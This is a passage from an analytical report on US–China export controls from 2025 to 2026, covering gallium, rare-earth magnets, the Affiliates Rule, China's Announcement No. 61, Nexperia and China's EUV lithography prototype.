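Producers outside China would thus add output equal to nearly half of what those countries had been using. In the baseline, this would take almost all of their spare capacity, most of which was in plants in countries that had stopped production years earlier. By Schnebele's count, Japan and Russia together made about 9 tonnes in 2025, the same as in 2024, and no other country outside China made any. The loss from a complete cut-off could therefore be closer to the high case, though rerouted and recycled metal has kept the actual cut-off partial.

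Other simplifications make the effect on particular industries uncertain. Nassar and colleagues treated different forms of each metal as interchangeable, but a lens maker cannot use germanium oxide until someone has refined it and grown it into a crystal. They also assumed that gallium chips go to the same mix of customers as chips in general, which probably understates the effect on radar and radio equipment and overstates it for ordinary computers. They left out finished devices that foreign factories could no longer make. CSIS estimates that the United States uses up to 200 tonnes of gallium a year, including the gallium in imported wafers, magnets and LEDs, which is ten times the official figure. Nor did they model customers switching between products, for example from wireless equipment to fibre, which would reduce the loss.

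Military harm is harder to express in GDP, which counts a missile-defence radar at its price whether or not the country urgently needs it. Hart and Funaiole cite an estimate that one battery of THAAD, an American missile-defence system, requires about 77 kilograms of gallium. That gallium would cost about $185,000 at May 2026 prices, a trivial part of the battery's cost. The Pentagon would therefore pay almost any price, but would have trouble finding the metal in the right form while China refuses all sales for military use.

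The amounts are also small enough for a reserve to cover. The 3.4 tonnes held by American industrial users at the end of 2025 would be enough for about 44 batteries if the government could direct it to that use. In 2023, however, the Defense Department's strategic stockpile held germanium but no gallium, according to a Reuters report cited by the United Nations University.

Carnegie Endowment researchers think that China chose niche metals to hurt strategic industries without disturbing global commodity markets. The exports in the model were worth roughly $90 million a year at 2023 prices, while the central estimate of the loss to the American economy was $3.4 billion, or nearly $40 for each dollar of sales China would lose. The low cost to China made its threat credible, but Washington could readily accept a loss of that size to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China.

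## April to June 2025: rare-earth magnets

The American government found the loss of Chinese magnets much harder to bear than the loss of Chinese gallium. On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within two months factories in North America, Europe and Japan had stopped work for lack of small parts, and American officials were negotiating over export controls they had previously kept out of trade talks.

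### From ore to motor

Most neodymium and praseodymium comes from hard rock, which miners crush and concentrate. Most dysprosium and terbium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar, where weathering has released the rare-earth atoms from granite and left them loosely attached to the clay. Miners can wash them out with a salt solution, often without digging. The IEA's *Rare earth elements* reports that Myanmar mined over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, about as much as China did, and that the two together mined 83%. Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026) reports an American mining executive's estimate that Myanmar's current share of heavy rare earths is above 90%. Even on the lower figure, China imports much of the ore behind its strongest threat, so its control over these elements comes mainly from refining.

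Refiners have to separate elements that behave almost identically. They dissolve the mixture in acid and stir it with an oily solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. When the liquids settle apart, the ratio between the two elements has shifted a little, and the refiner repeats the step:

final ratio = starting ratio × (separation factor)^(number of stages)

With a separation factor of 1.5, an equal mixture of two rare earths needs 17 perfect stages to reach a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. Real stages separate less completely, and a refinery has many pairs to separate, so a large plant links hundreds of tanks. The IEA lists the data needed to balance such a plant among the knowledge gaps outside China.

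Other plants turn the oxides into metal, often by passing a current through a bath of molten salt, and melt the metal with iron and boron. They cool the alloy quickly into flakes and mill these into a powder with grains a few thousandths of a millimetre across. A press squeezes the powder in a magnetic field, which aligns the grains. Heating then fuses the grains into a solid block, a step called sintering. The manufacturer cuts, coats and magnetises the block.

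The IEA estimates that China mined 60% and refined 91% of the four main magnet elements in 2024. China's share of sintered magnet production has risen from about half in 2005, when Japan made nearly all the rest, to 94%. Japan is still the second-largest producer, with about 5%.

### What dysprosium and terbium do

A magnet weakens when some of its grains flip their direction of magnetisation. Heat reduces its resistance to flipping, which is called coercivity. The magnets in an electric motor have to withstand both heat and an opposing field from the motor's coils. Replacing some of a magnet's neodymium with dysprosium or terbium ties the magnetisation more firmly to one direction. The IEA says the best neodymium magnets can withstand temperatures as high as 230°C.

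Adding heavy rare earths also weakens the magnet, because their magnetism points against that of the iron. So manufacturers often coat a finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heat it, which makes the metal seep in along the boundaries between grains, where the magnetization tends to start flipping. This method, called grain boundary diffusion, uses less of the scarce metal. The IEA found only one supplier of the equipment outside China and reported that its machines cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

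The main motor of an electric car needs 2 to 4 kilograms of neodymium magnets, while a conventional car has a few hundred grams in its sensors, speakers and small motors. Dysprosium usually makes up a few per cent of a heat-resistant magnet. Making a 3-kilogram set with 3% dysprosium takes about 100 grams of dysprosium oxide, worth roughly $30 at Chinese prices in August 2026 and $150 in Rotterdam. A carmaker could easily pay either price, but it cannot finish the car without the magnets.

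Fighter aircraft use far more. The IEA calculates that the 57,000 tonnes of magnets China exported in 2025 contained as much rare earth as 44,000 F-35 jets. Rare earths make up about 30% of a neodymium magnet's weight, which implies roughly 400 kilograms of rare earths per jet. Aircraft and missiles also use samarium-cobalt magnets, which resist heat better than neodymium ones, and samarium was on China's list too.

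### Yttrium and scandium in chip factories

The list also included two metals that chip factories use, one of which is yttrium. Many etching machines carve wafers with fluorine-based plasmas, which also attack the machine's walls and can make them shed particles onto the chips. Toolmakers coat the walls with yttrium oxide because fluorine barely affects it. The coating still wears, so factories keep needing new parts.

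Phone makers use a film of aluminium scandium nitride in filters that separate radio bands. A machine deposits the film by bombarding a metal plate, called a sputtering target, to knock atoms onto the wafer. China's rule covers scandium and yttrium targets, and one of the customs codes it lists for them is for parts of chipmaking machinery.

Chipmakers compete for yttrium with jet engine makers, who use it in heat-resistant coatings. The market is so small that modest changes in demand can move the price sharply. On 17 November 2026, high-purity yttrium oxide sold for about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and about $9 in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). Gallium's price gap that month was only twelvefold.

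### The rule of 4 April

China issued the rule two days after President Trump announced new tariffs on most of America's trading partners. A ministry spokesperson cited national security and non-proliferation (CGTN, *China announces export control measures on certain rare earth-related items*, 2025), but the timing left little doubt that China was retaliating.

*Announcement No. 18 of 2025* from China's Ministry of Commerce requires exporters to get a licence for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, for their alloys, oxides and compounds, and for magnets containing samarium, terbium or dysprosium. Neodymium and praseodymium are not on the list, so a plain neodymium magnet needs no licence, but it looks the same as one containing dysprosium. Exporters must state on the customs declaration whether the goods are controlled, and officers hold the shipment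 while they query a doubtful answer. Makers of uncontrolled magnets could therefore also face delays.

Applicants must submit the sales contract, a technical description of the goods, and documents showing who will use them and for what. Foreign companies complained that officials also wanted confidential details about their production and customers. Chinese regulations give the ministry 45 working days to decide, so it would have had until about 10 June to rule on an application it accepted on the first working day after the announcement.

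Exports to almost every country stopped because the rule applied to all destinations and took effect the day it was announced. Magnet buyers had no time to stock up, whereas gallium buyers had had four weeks before their licensing rule began. The few magnet factories outside China also relied on Chinese dysprosium and terbium.

### Exports fall and factories stop

China exported about 58,000 tonnes of magnets in 2024, an average of about 4,800 a month. The table uses Chinese customs figures. May's total is calculated from the May-to-June rise reported in Trivium China's *June REEcovery of magnet exports positive but far from whole picture* (2025). The later totals come from Li's *EU share of China's rare earth magnet shipments jumps in June* (2025), Kitco (2025), The Telegraph India's *China's rare earth magnet exports dip 6.1% in September* (2025) and *China's October rare earth magnet exports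 fall, but US shipments surge* (2025). The figures for exports to the United States come from the last of these articles and Bloomberg Government's *China's Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025). The two marked "about" are calculated from the monthly changes.

| Month in 2025 | Magnet exports to all countries, tonnes | To the United States, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 2,600 | – |
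| May | About 1,240 | 46 |
| June | 3,188 | About 350 |
| July | 5,577 | 619 |
| August | 6,146 | – |
| September | 5,774 | About 420 |
| October | 5,473 | 656 |

From April to June, exports fell about 7,400 tonnes short of the normal level, or six to seven weeks of trade. Buyers recovered most of this later, and total exports in 2025 were only about 1,000 tonnes lower than in 2024. Many factories, however, held too little stock to wait.

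Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May. Suzuki halted production of its Swift small car in Japan late that month. In early June CLEPA, the European car-parts association, said that several production lines had shut down and that China had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of licence applications submitted since April. Neither the Explorer nor the Swift is a battery-electric car, so a shortage of the few hundred grams of magnets in a conventional vehicle was enough to stop a line. Companies with larger stocks had more time. Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets for their electric and hybrid models, according to *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026).

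Some of the fall was probably administrative, because officials had to process hundreds of applications under a new rule. But some of it seems deliberate, since May exports to the United States were 93% below their 2024 average, while exports to all other countries were about 72% below theirs. Beijing then let Europe recover first, and nearly half of June's shipments went to the European Union.

### Geneva, the May counter-moves and London

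By mid-April American tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145%, and China charged 125% in return. Negotiators met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May and agreed to cut the rates to 30% and 10% for 90 days. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. American officials expected magnet shipments to resume, but China could argue that a rule covering every country was not a measure against the United States.

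The truce ran into trouble within days, when the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend processors could breach American export rules, even outside the United States. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says China then stopped rare-earth exports entirely. Customs recorded more than a thousand tonnes of magnet exports in May, so this overstates the halt in magnet exports, though it is nearly right for shipments to America.

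Washington looked for exports that China would miss as badly as the United States missed magnets. In late May the Commerce Department began sending letters to individual companies, which let it require export licences without publishing a new rule. The letters covered chip-design software, a market dominated by Synopsys, Cadence and the German group Siemens. They also covered ethane, a component of natural gas that Chinese factories turn into plastics. The department suspended licences for machine tools and aviation equipment, including engines for China's C919 airliner. CSIS finds no clear national-security reason to control ethane. The ethane control was also costly to American producers, since China bought nearly half of their ethane exports.

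Trump and Xi Jinping spoke by phone on 5 June, and negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. The table shows the resulting changes.

| Measure | In force since | After the London deal |
|---|---|---|
| China's licensing of seven rare earths | April 2025 | Rule kept; China promised to approve eligible applications |
| American controls on chip-design software and ethane | Late May 2025 | Lifted in early July |
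| American suspension of licences for aircraft engines, other aviation equipment and machine tools | Late May 2025 | Lifted |
| American licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 processor | April 2025 | Requirement kept; Washington promised licences in July |
| Tariffs of 30% on Chinese goods and 10% on American goods | May 2025 | Unchanged |
| Controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory | 2019 to 2024 | Unchanged |

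Trump also said that Chinese students could keep attending American universities, after his administration had threatened to revoke visas. According to CSIS, Washington also promised, at least implicitly, to hold back new export controls on China.

The H20 is the hardest concession to attribute. The Commerce Department blocked its sale to China a few days after the rare-earth rule appeared. CSIS includes the reversal in the June deal, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked it to magnets when the government announced it in mid-July. But Nvidia had lobbied hard against the restriction, and some officials thought selling a weaker chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Magnets may therefore have decided the timing of a change the administration already had other reasons to make.

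### The recovery and its limits

China did not repeal the April rule. *China's October rare earth exports rise 9% from September* (Howe, 2025) reported that the April restrictions appeared to remain in place when China paused its wider October controls after the Busan summit. The ministry maintains that it approves legitimate civilian applications, according to Global Times' *China's Jan-July rare-earth exports fall 10%* (2026).

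China's worldwide magnet exports reached record levels in the first half of 2026, but Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, found that shipments to the United States and, since January, Japan did not rise with them. Shipments to the United States averaged 479 tonnes a month in that period, compared with 586 tonnes from 2022 to 2024, according to Bloomberg's *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026). These figures exclude magnets inside finished products, so they do not measure total American dependence. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called China's compliance "not perfect", though senior officials were reluctant to press the matter. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *China rare earth magnet exports to US drop before Xi-Trump meet* (2026) said before the September 2026 summit that China hoped to offer additional licences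 as a bargaining chip.

Foreign magnet makers have had a harder time than magnet buyers because the makers need dysprosium and terbium as raw materials. Investing News Network cites customs data showing that China shipped no dysprosium or terbium oxide to Japan in 2026. Japan still imported 212 tonnes of finished Chinese magnets in August, 17% less than a year earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026).

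Prices show the same scarcity. On 27 August 2026 Fastmarkets priced dysprosium oxide at $1,250–1,675 a kilogram in Rotterdam and $270–330 for export from China. Terbium oxide cost $4,200–5,000 in Rotterdam and $1,180–1,270 in China. By the end of September, Benchmark Mineral Intelligence priced European dysprosium oxide at 16.3 times the Chinese domestic price, up from 6.8 times three months earlier. The two agencies' ratios are not directly comparable, but both recorded steep rises that autumn. American buyers were stocking up before 1 January 2027, when the Pentagon will stop buying magnets that contain Chinese material. Neodymium and praseodymium, which need no licence, became cheaper outside China over the same quarter.

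In the first ten months of 2026, China's exports of rare-earth ores, metals and compounds fell 8.7% by weight but rose 46.4% in value, according to ANI's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). Their average value per tonne therefore rose about 60%. Because oxides are scarce and magnets comparatively plentiful, foreign manufacturers also have a reason to keep buying finished magnets from China. Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* argues that Western governments have concentrated on mines and refineries, although China's leverage is equally strong in products such as magnets and wafers. The difference in availability between oxides and magnets supports that argument.

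### What moved Washington

Tariffs and financial markets explain the Geneva truce better than the magnet shortage does. American tariffs of 145% and Chinese tariffs of 125% had made much of the trade between the two countries unprofitable. Share prices had fallen sharply in early April, and Trump had paused his highest tariffs on other countries on 9 April, during a sell-off of US government bonds. The magnet shortage had barely reached American car plants when the negotiators met.

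That explanation fits the London talks much less well. Tariff rates did not change there, and both sides bargained over export licences. By then the shortage had stopped production at Ford, and the Americans wanted magnets above all. China got the US to remove its May controls about ten weeks after introducing its own licensing rule, whereas six months of the gallium ban had brought no comparable concession.

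Price cannot explain the difference, because both materials are cheap relative to the products that need them. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a vehicle's value, and the IEA estimates that tripling their price would add 0.1% to the cost of a car. Gallium users could draw on recycled metal and on suppliers in third countries, and any shortages at defence companies stayed mostly out of sight, whereas a car plant closure becomes public within days and puts thousands of people out of work, at least for a time.

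Washington gave up less in London than the list of concessions suggests. It had introduced the software, ethane and aviation measures only weeks earlier to get magnets moving, so removing them mostly restored the position of mid-May. Beyond that, China gained access to the H20, a weakened processor, and an implicit promise of restraint that held only until late September. The magnet rule compelled Washington to reverse recent measures and the control on one processor, but the core of the denial policy, including the controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, stayed in place.

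CSIS argues that the bargain also makes it harder to persuade allies to join new American controls, because Washington traded away measures once described as non-negotiable. It also reports that Beijing moved funding to Chinese makers of chip-design software during the cut-off, and that the effort continued after American suppliers returned.

Camba doubts that China can repeat its success. Like the Carnegie Endowment researchers, he argues that the leverage is strongest at the start and weakens with use. That is plausible for the interruption in magnet trade, since a modest reserve would cover the six or seven weeks of trade that buyers lost in 2025. It is less convincing for dysprosium and terbium, whose prices outside China were still climbing 18 months later. Camba also says that Chinese manufacturers absorb much of the shock, citing a 40% rise in the domestic price of neodymium-praseodymium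 oxide in August 2025, but the April rule did not cover that material. In autumn 2026, Chinese magnet makers were paying a small fraction of what their foreign competitors paid for the elements the rule did cover.

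## September to November 2025: controls that reach into third countries

Washington kept its London promise of restraint until 29 September 2025. On that day the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its blacklist to unlisted companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China claimed the right to license certain goods containing Chinese rare earths that foreign companies make abroad and sell to one another. The new measures affected the Netherlands almost at once, through Nexperia, a maker of cheap car chips.

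### The Affiliates Rule

Before the Affiliates Rule, Entity List restrictions covered a named company and its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS had found that listed companies could get around the restrictions by setting up new firms, which BIS then had to identify and list one by one. The rule, which BIS set out in the Federal Register (2025), applies the restrictions automatically to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or through other firms. BIS borrowed the threshold from the Treasury's financial sanctions.

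BIS adds together the stakes of different listed owners. In its example, Company A faces the strictest licensing terms and owns 35% of Company C, while Company B faces milder terms and owns 15%. Together they own half of C, so A's terms apply to C. If C owns half of Company D, those terms apply to D as well, even though A and B together indirectly own only 25% of it (0.5 × 0.5). If an exporter knows that a company has a listed shareholder but not how much that shareholder owns, the exporter must find out or apply for a licence.

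The rule depends on ownership, not control, as the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) points out. A listed company that holds 49% of another firm's shares and most of its board seats doesn't trigger the rule, though BIS tells exporters to treat such ties as a warning sign.

BIS expected the rule to bring few extra applications. Its later notice suspending the rule, also in the Federal Register (2025), estimated that the suspension would reduce applications by 245 over a year. That number is a poor measure of lost trade, since exporters seldom apply when they expect a refusal.

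### How American licensing follows goods abroad

The Affiliates Rule matters more because some American controls also apply to goods that never enter the United States. BIS can claim authority over a foreign-made product under the de minimis rule, based on the share of its value that comes from controlled American parts, usually with a threshold of 25%. It can also do so under the foreign direct product rule, based on how the product was made.

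BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* place a foreign product under American jurisdiction if it comes directly from certain American technology or software. The same applies if a factory made the product with essential equipment, including testing machines, that was itself a direct product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so a wafer from Taiwan can meet the second condition without containing any American parts.

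Besides establishing jurisdiction, each version of the rule specifies a destination or buyer that makes a licence necessary, such as Russia, a supercomputer in China or particular companies on the Entity List. This let Washington stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei in 2020 without restricting TSMC's other customers. The rule had 11 versions by October 2026, according to the Japanese consultancy Timewell (2026).

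The December 2024 version for chipmaking equipment is the broadest in that it applies to foreign machines containing any American-origin chip. BIS counts chips made with American tools as American, and *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) concludes that this covers effectively every chip on earth. But BIS exempted countries whose own controls it considered adequate, including the Netherlands and Japan.

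The Affiliates Rule combined these powers. If a listed company was subject to a foreign direct product rule, that rule would also apply to any foreign firm in which the company had a large enough stake.

### China's Announcement No. 61

MOFCOM responded on 9 October 2025. Its main measure, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), covers three kinds of sale by foreign companies outside China.

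| What the foreign company sells | Condition for needing a Chinese licence | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets, sputtering targets, and parts containing the magnets, made abroad | Listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of the item's value | 1 December 2025 |
| Listed materials, magnets and targets made abroad | The producer used Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling | 1 December 2025 |
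| Listed goods made in China | None beyond Chinese origin | 9 October 2025 |

Only the seven rare earths that China had put under licence in April count towards the 0.1%, so neodymium doesn't. The seven count mostly as metals and alloys, though dysprosium and terbium oxides count too.

The 0.1% threshold is so low that it would catch almost any magnet containing dysprosium. The magnets for one electric car motor take about $30 of dysprosium oxide at Chinese prices, so they would be exempt only if they were worth more than $30,000. The usual American threshold is 25%, though it counts all controlled American content and applies to a much wider range of goods.

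No. 61 also tells officials how to decide applications:

- They refuse, in principle, any sale to a foreign military user, or for a use that could improve military capabilities. They also refuse companies on China's own control lists and any subsidiary in which such a company holds at least 50%.
- They decide case by case on goods for logic chips at 14 nm or below and memory chips with 256 or more layers, and on goods for the equipment and materials that make them. The same applies to research on AI with potential military uses.
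- They require no licence for emergency medicine or disaster relief, only a notification within ten working days of the export.

The American rules of October 2022 used nearly the same threshold, 16/14 nm, to keep tools out of advanced Chinese factories. China's rule would have given its officials a say over magnets and targets for the equivalent factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The 50% test also resembles the Affiliates Rule, but the Chinese text mentions only a parent company's holding, not the combined stakes of several listed firms.

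MOFCOM has few means of inspecting a motor factory in Germany, so the notice relies on declarations from sellers. Each seller must declare the Chinese rare-earth content to the next buyer. The buyer must then seek a licence before re-exporting the goods or a covered product made from them, and must pass on a declaration of its own. A company that ignored the rule could lose its supply of dysprosium, which gives the rule some force in places where Chinese courts have no power.

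There is some evidence that export controls need this kind of reach to be effective. In 2019 Japan began to require licences for chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Allen and Goldston cite a World Bank analysis which found that Japanese producers moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. Under No. 61's technology clause, a Chinese magnet maker couldn't avoid the controls this way.

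Other measures the ministry released with it added five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) to the licensing list, along with rare-earth processing equipment, battery materials and superhard materials, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More*. Announcement No. 62 covered technology, including help with assembling and maintaining production lines. Most of these measures were due to start on 8 November (Mayer Brown, 2025).

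The ministry said foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths on to military users. Its spokesperson called the scope limited and promised easier licensing, as CLS Fintech's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025) reported. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* traces the legal basis for controlling foreign-made goods to an article in China's export regulations of October 2024, a year earlier. Officials could hardly have drafted the whole package in the ten days after the Affiliates Rule, so the rule probably explains the package's timing better than its content.

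### One machine, three governments

Suppose ASML sells a Taiwanese chipmaker a standard EUV machine for $200 million, and the motors that move the machine's wafer and mask contain magnets with Chinese dysprosium.

| Government | What decides the matter | Licence for the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines are on the European Union's list of dual-use goods | Needed |
| United States | American content and technology, then destination and buyer | Normally none |
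| China, had No. 61 taken full effect | Value of the listed rare earths | Probably none for the whole machine; needed for many parts |

Any sale of a listed machine outside the EU needs a Dutch licence. The US 25% test would probably not apply, because the Commerce Department's earlier audit had found too little American content. Taiwan is not in the country groups in the foreign direct product rules, and the equipment rules exempt Dutch exporters anyway. The sale would need a US licence, however, if the buyer planned to use the machine to make chips for Huawei.

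It is less clear whether China's rules cover a finished ASML scanner. Its lasers don't bring it under No. 61, because the notice lists only magnets and sputtering targets, and ASML's main lasers use gases rather than rare-earth crystals. Its magnets could, but the list mentions "parts, components, and modules" that contain them, and a finished scanner is arguably none of these. However, the model declaration attached to the notice suggests that a scanner is covered, since it extends the 0.1% test to any product that can be used independently.

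If the test does apply to the whole machine, the listed rare earths would have to be worth

0.1% × $200 million = $200,000

At the Rotterdam prices of August 2026, that sum would buy about 140 kilograms of dysprosium oxide, enough for about four tonnes of magnets with 3% dysprosium. At Chinese prices, it would buy enough for about 20 tonnes. The motors probably contain less than either amount, so the machine would not need a licence.

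Spare parts could reach the threshold more easily. A replacement stage worth $1 million would need only 20 kilograms of such magnets at Rotterdam prices, or 100 at Chinese prices. A loose Chinese magnet would need a licence whatever its value. The rule would also affect ASML as a buyer, because a supplier in Japan or the United States would need Chinese permission to send it a motor. MOFCOM would decide case by case because the motor would go into equipment for advanced chips, but it would in principle refuse if it judged that the chips could improve a foreign military's capabilities.

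ASML said little about this in public, though its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said around the time of its October results that it had enough stock to cope in the short term. An unnamed source quoted by Geopolitechs said the company was bracing for the re-export clause and lobbying Dutch and American officials for alternatives. ASML declined to comment. Its stock would have protected its assembly lines for a while, but would not have helped it ship a spare stage that needed a Chinese licence to leave the Netherlands.

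### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes billions of simple transistors and diodes for cars and household electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019, and Washington put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. The Affiliates Rule therefore covered Nexperia from the day the rule took effect.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government invoked a previously unused 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to block major changes at Nexperia, citing risks to Europe's technological security. In early October a court in Amsterdam removed Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and took away most of Wingtech's voting rights. Court papers show that American officials had told the Dutch foreign ministry in June that Zhang would almost certainly have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption from the coming rule. The Dutch economy minister denied acting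 under American pressure, and the court had its own reasons for concern about how Zhang ran the company.

China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. The ban worked because Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent them to China for cutting and packaging. About 70% of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The parts were worth only a few cents each, but the ban disrupted carmakers, as a shortage of small magnets had disrupted Ford in May. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, and Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages.

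After the Busan summit China began exempting chips for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. Nexperia remained divided. The Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese unit found Chinese suppliers instead. In November 2026 the unit's chief executive said the local supply chain now ran from design to finished chips, although the unit was still moving existing products over to it, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026).

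The court's measures against Zhang and Wingtech are still in force. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants over the rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech has rejected a plan to split the business, and Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thinks the two halves could reunite (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026). The Dutch intervention kept the European half out of Wingtech's hands but pushed the Chinese half towards independence. A second export ban would hurt carmakers less if they have found other suppliers by then.

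### The Busan truce

Trump answered China's October measures by threatening an extra 100% tariff and controls on "critical software" from 1 November. He and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend the newest measures. The table lists the terms on export controls.

| Measure | What the truce did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | Suspended from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
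| China's October announcements (Nos. 55–58, 61 and 62) | Suspended from 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026 | Suspended for two more months |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to American buyers | Suspended until 27 November 2026 | Suspended through 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on sales to the American military | Nothing | In force |
| China's licensing of gallium and germanium (2023) and seven rare earths (April 2025) | Rules kept; the White House said China would issue general licences | In force |
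| Western controls on lithography machines, and American controls on high-bandwidth memory | Nothing | In force |

Washington also halved its fentanyl-related tariff on Chinese goods to 10% and kept its higher "reciprocal" tariffs on hold. China promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028. Each side suspended its port fees on the other's ships for a year.

The two governments described the mineral terms differently. The White House presented the promised general licences as the de facto end of controls China had imposed since 2023, and Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* repeated that interpretation. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), describes the pause as covering only restrictions aimed at the United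 States. Gallium and dysprosium were scarce outside China through 2026, which fits her interpretation much better than the White House's.

The link between the Affiliates Rule and the October controls is clearer than the link between magnets and the H20 processor in June. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) describes a direct exchange of one for the other. China thus got Washington to suspend a rule that had been in force for six weeks, before China's own clauses on foreign-made goods had taken effect. The gallium ban was the only measure China gave up that it had been using for long, and it could still hold back gallium shipments through licensing.

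BIS confirmed the extension to 10 January 2027 in a rule it published on 9 November 2026, the last day of the original suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that BIS has neither withdrawn nor rewritten the Affiliates Rule. The rule's licence requirements will return automatically when the suspension ends, unless BIS acts again.

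## 2025 and 2026: China's EUV prototype and light sources

The Busan truce did not change the Western controls on lithography machines. Seven weeks later, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a machine that makes EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. Chinese companies have since displayed EUV light sources publicly and published their specifications. By a rough conversion, the most advanced of these sources delivers less light than ASML's sources did in 2012.

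### The machine in Shenzhen

According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team of former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the company's machines and finished China's EUV prototype in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced models are about the size of a school bus. The team tried to match that size but failed, and enlarged the design to get more power. Some recruits worked under false names. About 100 recent graduates take lithography parts apart and put them back together while cameras film their desks.

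Many of the prototype's parts come from older ASML machines or from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes through companies that hide the final buyer. It also contains export-controlled components from Nikon and Canon. Salvaged parts may be enough for one prototype, but a production line needs a steady supply of identical parts, and the AI Futures Project notes that an EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts. Controls on components could still hold China back after a prototype works.

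Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes that employs thousands of engineers. Chinese media had already reported in March 2025 that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in nearby Dongguan. According to that account, relayed by Asia Times, the state lithography company SMEE was assembling the machine with mirrors from the Changchun Institute of Optics and a light source from the Harbin Institute of Technology. The account may describe the same project.

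Almost everything known about the prototype comes from unnamed sources. Two people who knew the project described the machine and its builders to Reuters, and said the government aimed to make working chips on it by 2028. People close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters cites no document for either date. A third person confirmed Huawei's role, but only one person credited the Changchun institute with getting EUV light through the prototype's optics. The patents, recruitment notices and auction listings that Reuters cites are evidence of Chinese hiring and research in this field, but not of the machine itself.

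Outsiders have learned little more since then. Global Times mocked Reuters for relying on unnamed sources but did not deny that the laboratory existed. On 29 September 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign reporters that China was developing EUV equipment and still depended on DUV, but he gave no timetable (联合早报, *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备*). SiCarrier, the toolmaker close to Huawei, showed no EUV machine at its 2026 trade fair in Shenzhen and at most displayed a small model (聯合新聞網, *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*).

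Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) stated in August that the Shenzhen machine had not exposed a wafer. This is a stronger claim than that of Reuters, which said only that the machine had produced no working chips, because engineers can print test lines on a wafer long before they can make a chip. Tom's Hardware also mentions separate reports of a prototype built around an intercepted light source from Cymer, ASML's San Diego subsidiary. If that prototype is the Shenzhen machine, the light it makes is much weaker evidence that China can build its own light sources.

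A different rumour, that one of ASML's own EUV machines had reached China, spread in June 2026. *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia) reported that American officials were worried but ASML denied having shipped one. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reported that the rumour met mostly with ridicule. Even if a machine had been smuggled in, it would be hard to run without ASML's engineers, who help install and maintain every machine the company sells.

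### Langdao Silex's light source

In October 2026 a young Shanghai company, Langdao Silex (also translated as Landau Flint), exhibited an EUV light source at the China International Industry Fair but did not switch it on. The company's founder, Wang Hao, and his team came from a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, and its investors include a fund linked to SMIC. Like ASML's, the source uses a laser to turn droplets of tin into plasma.

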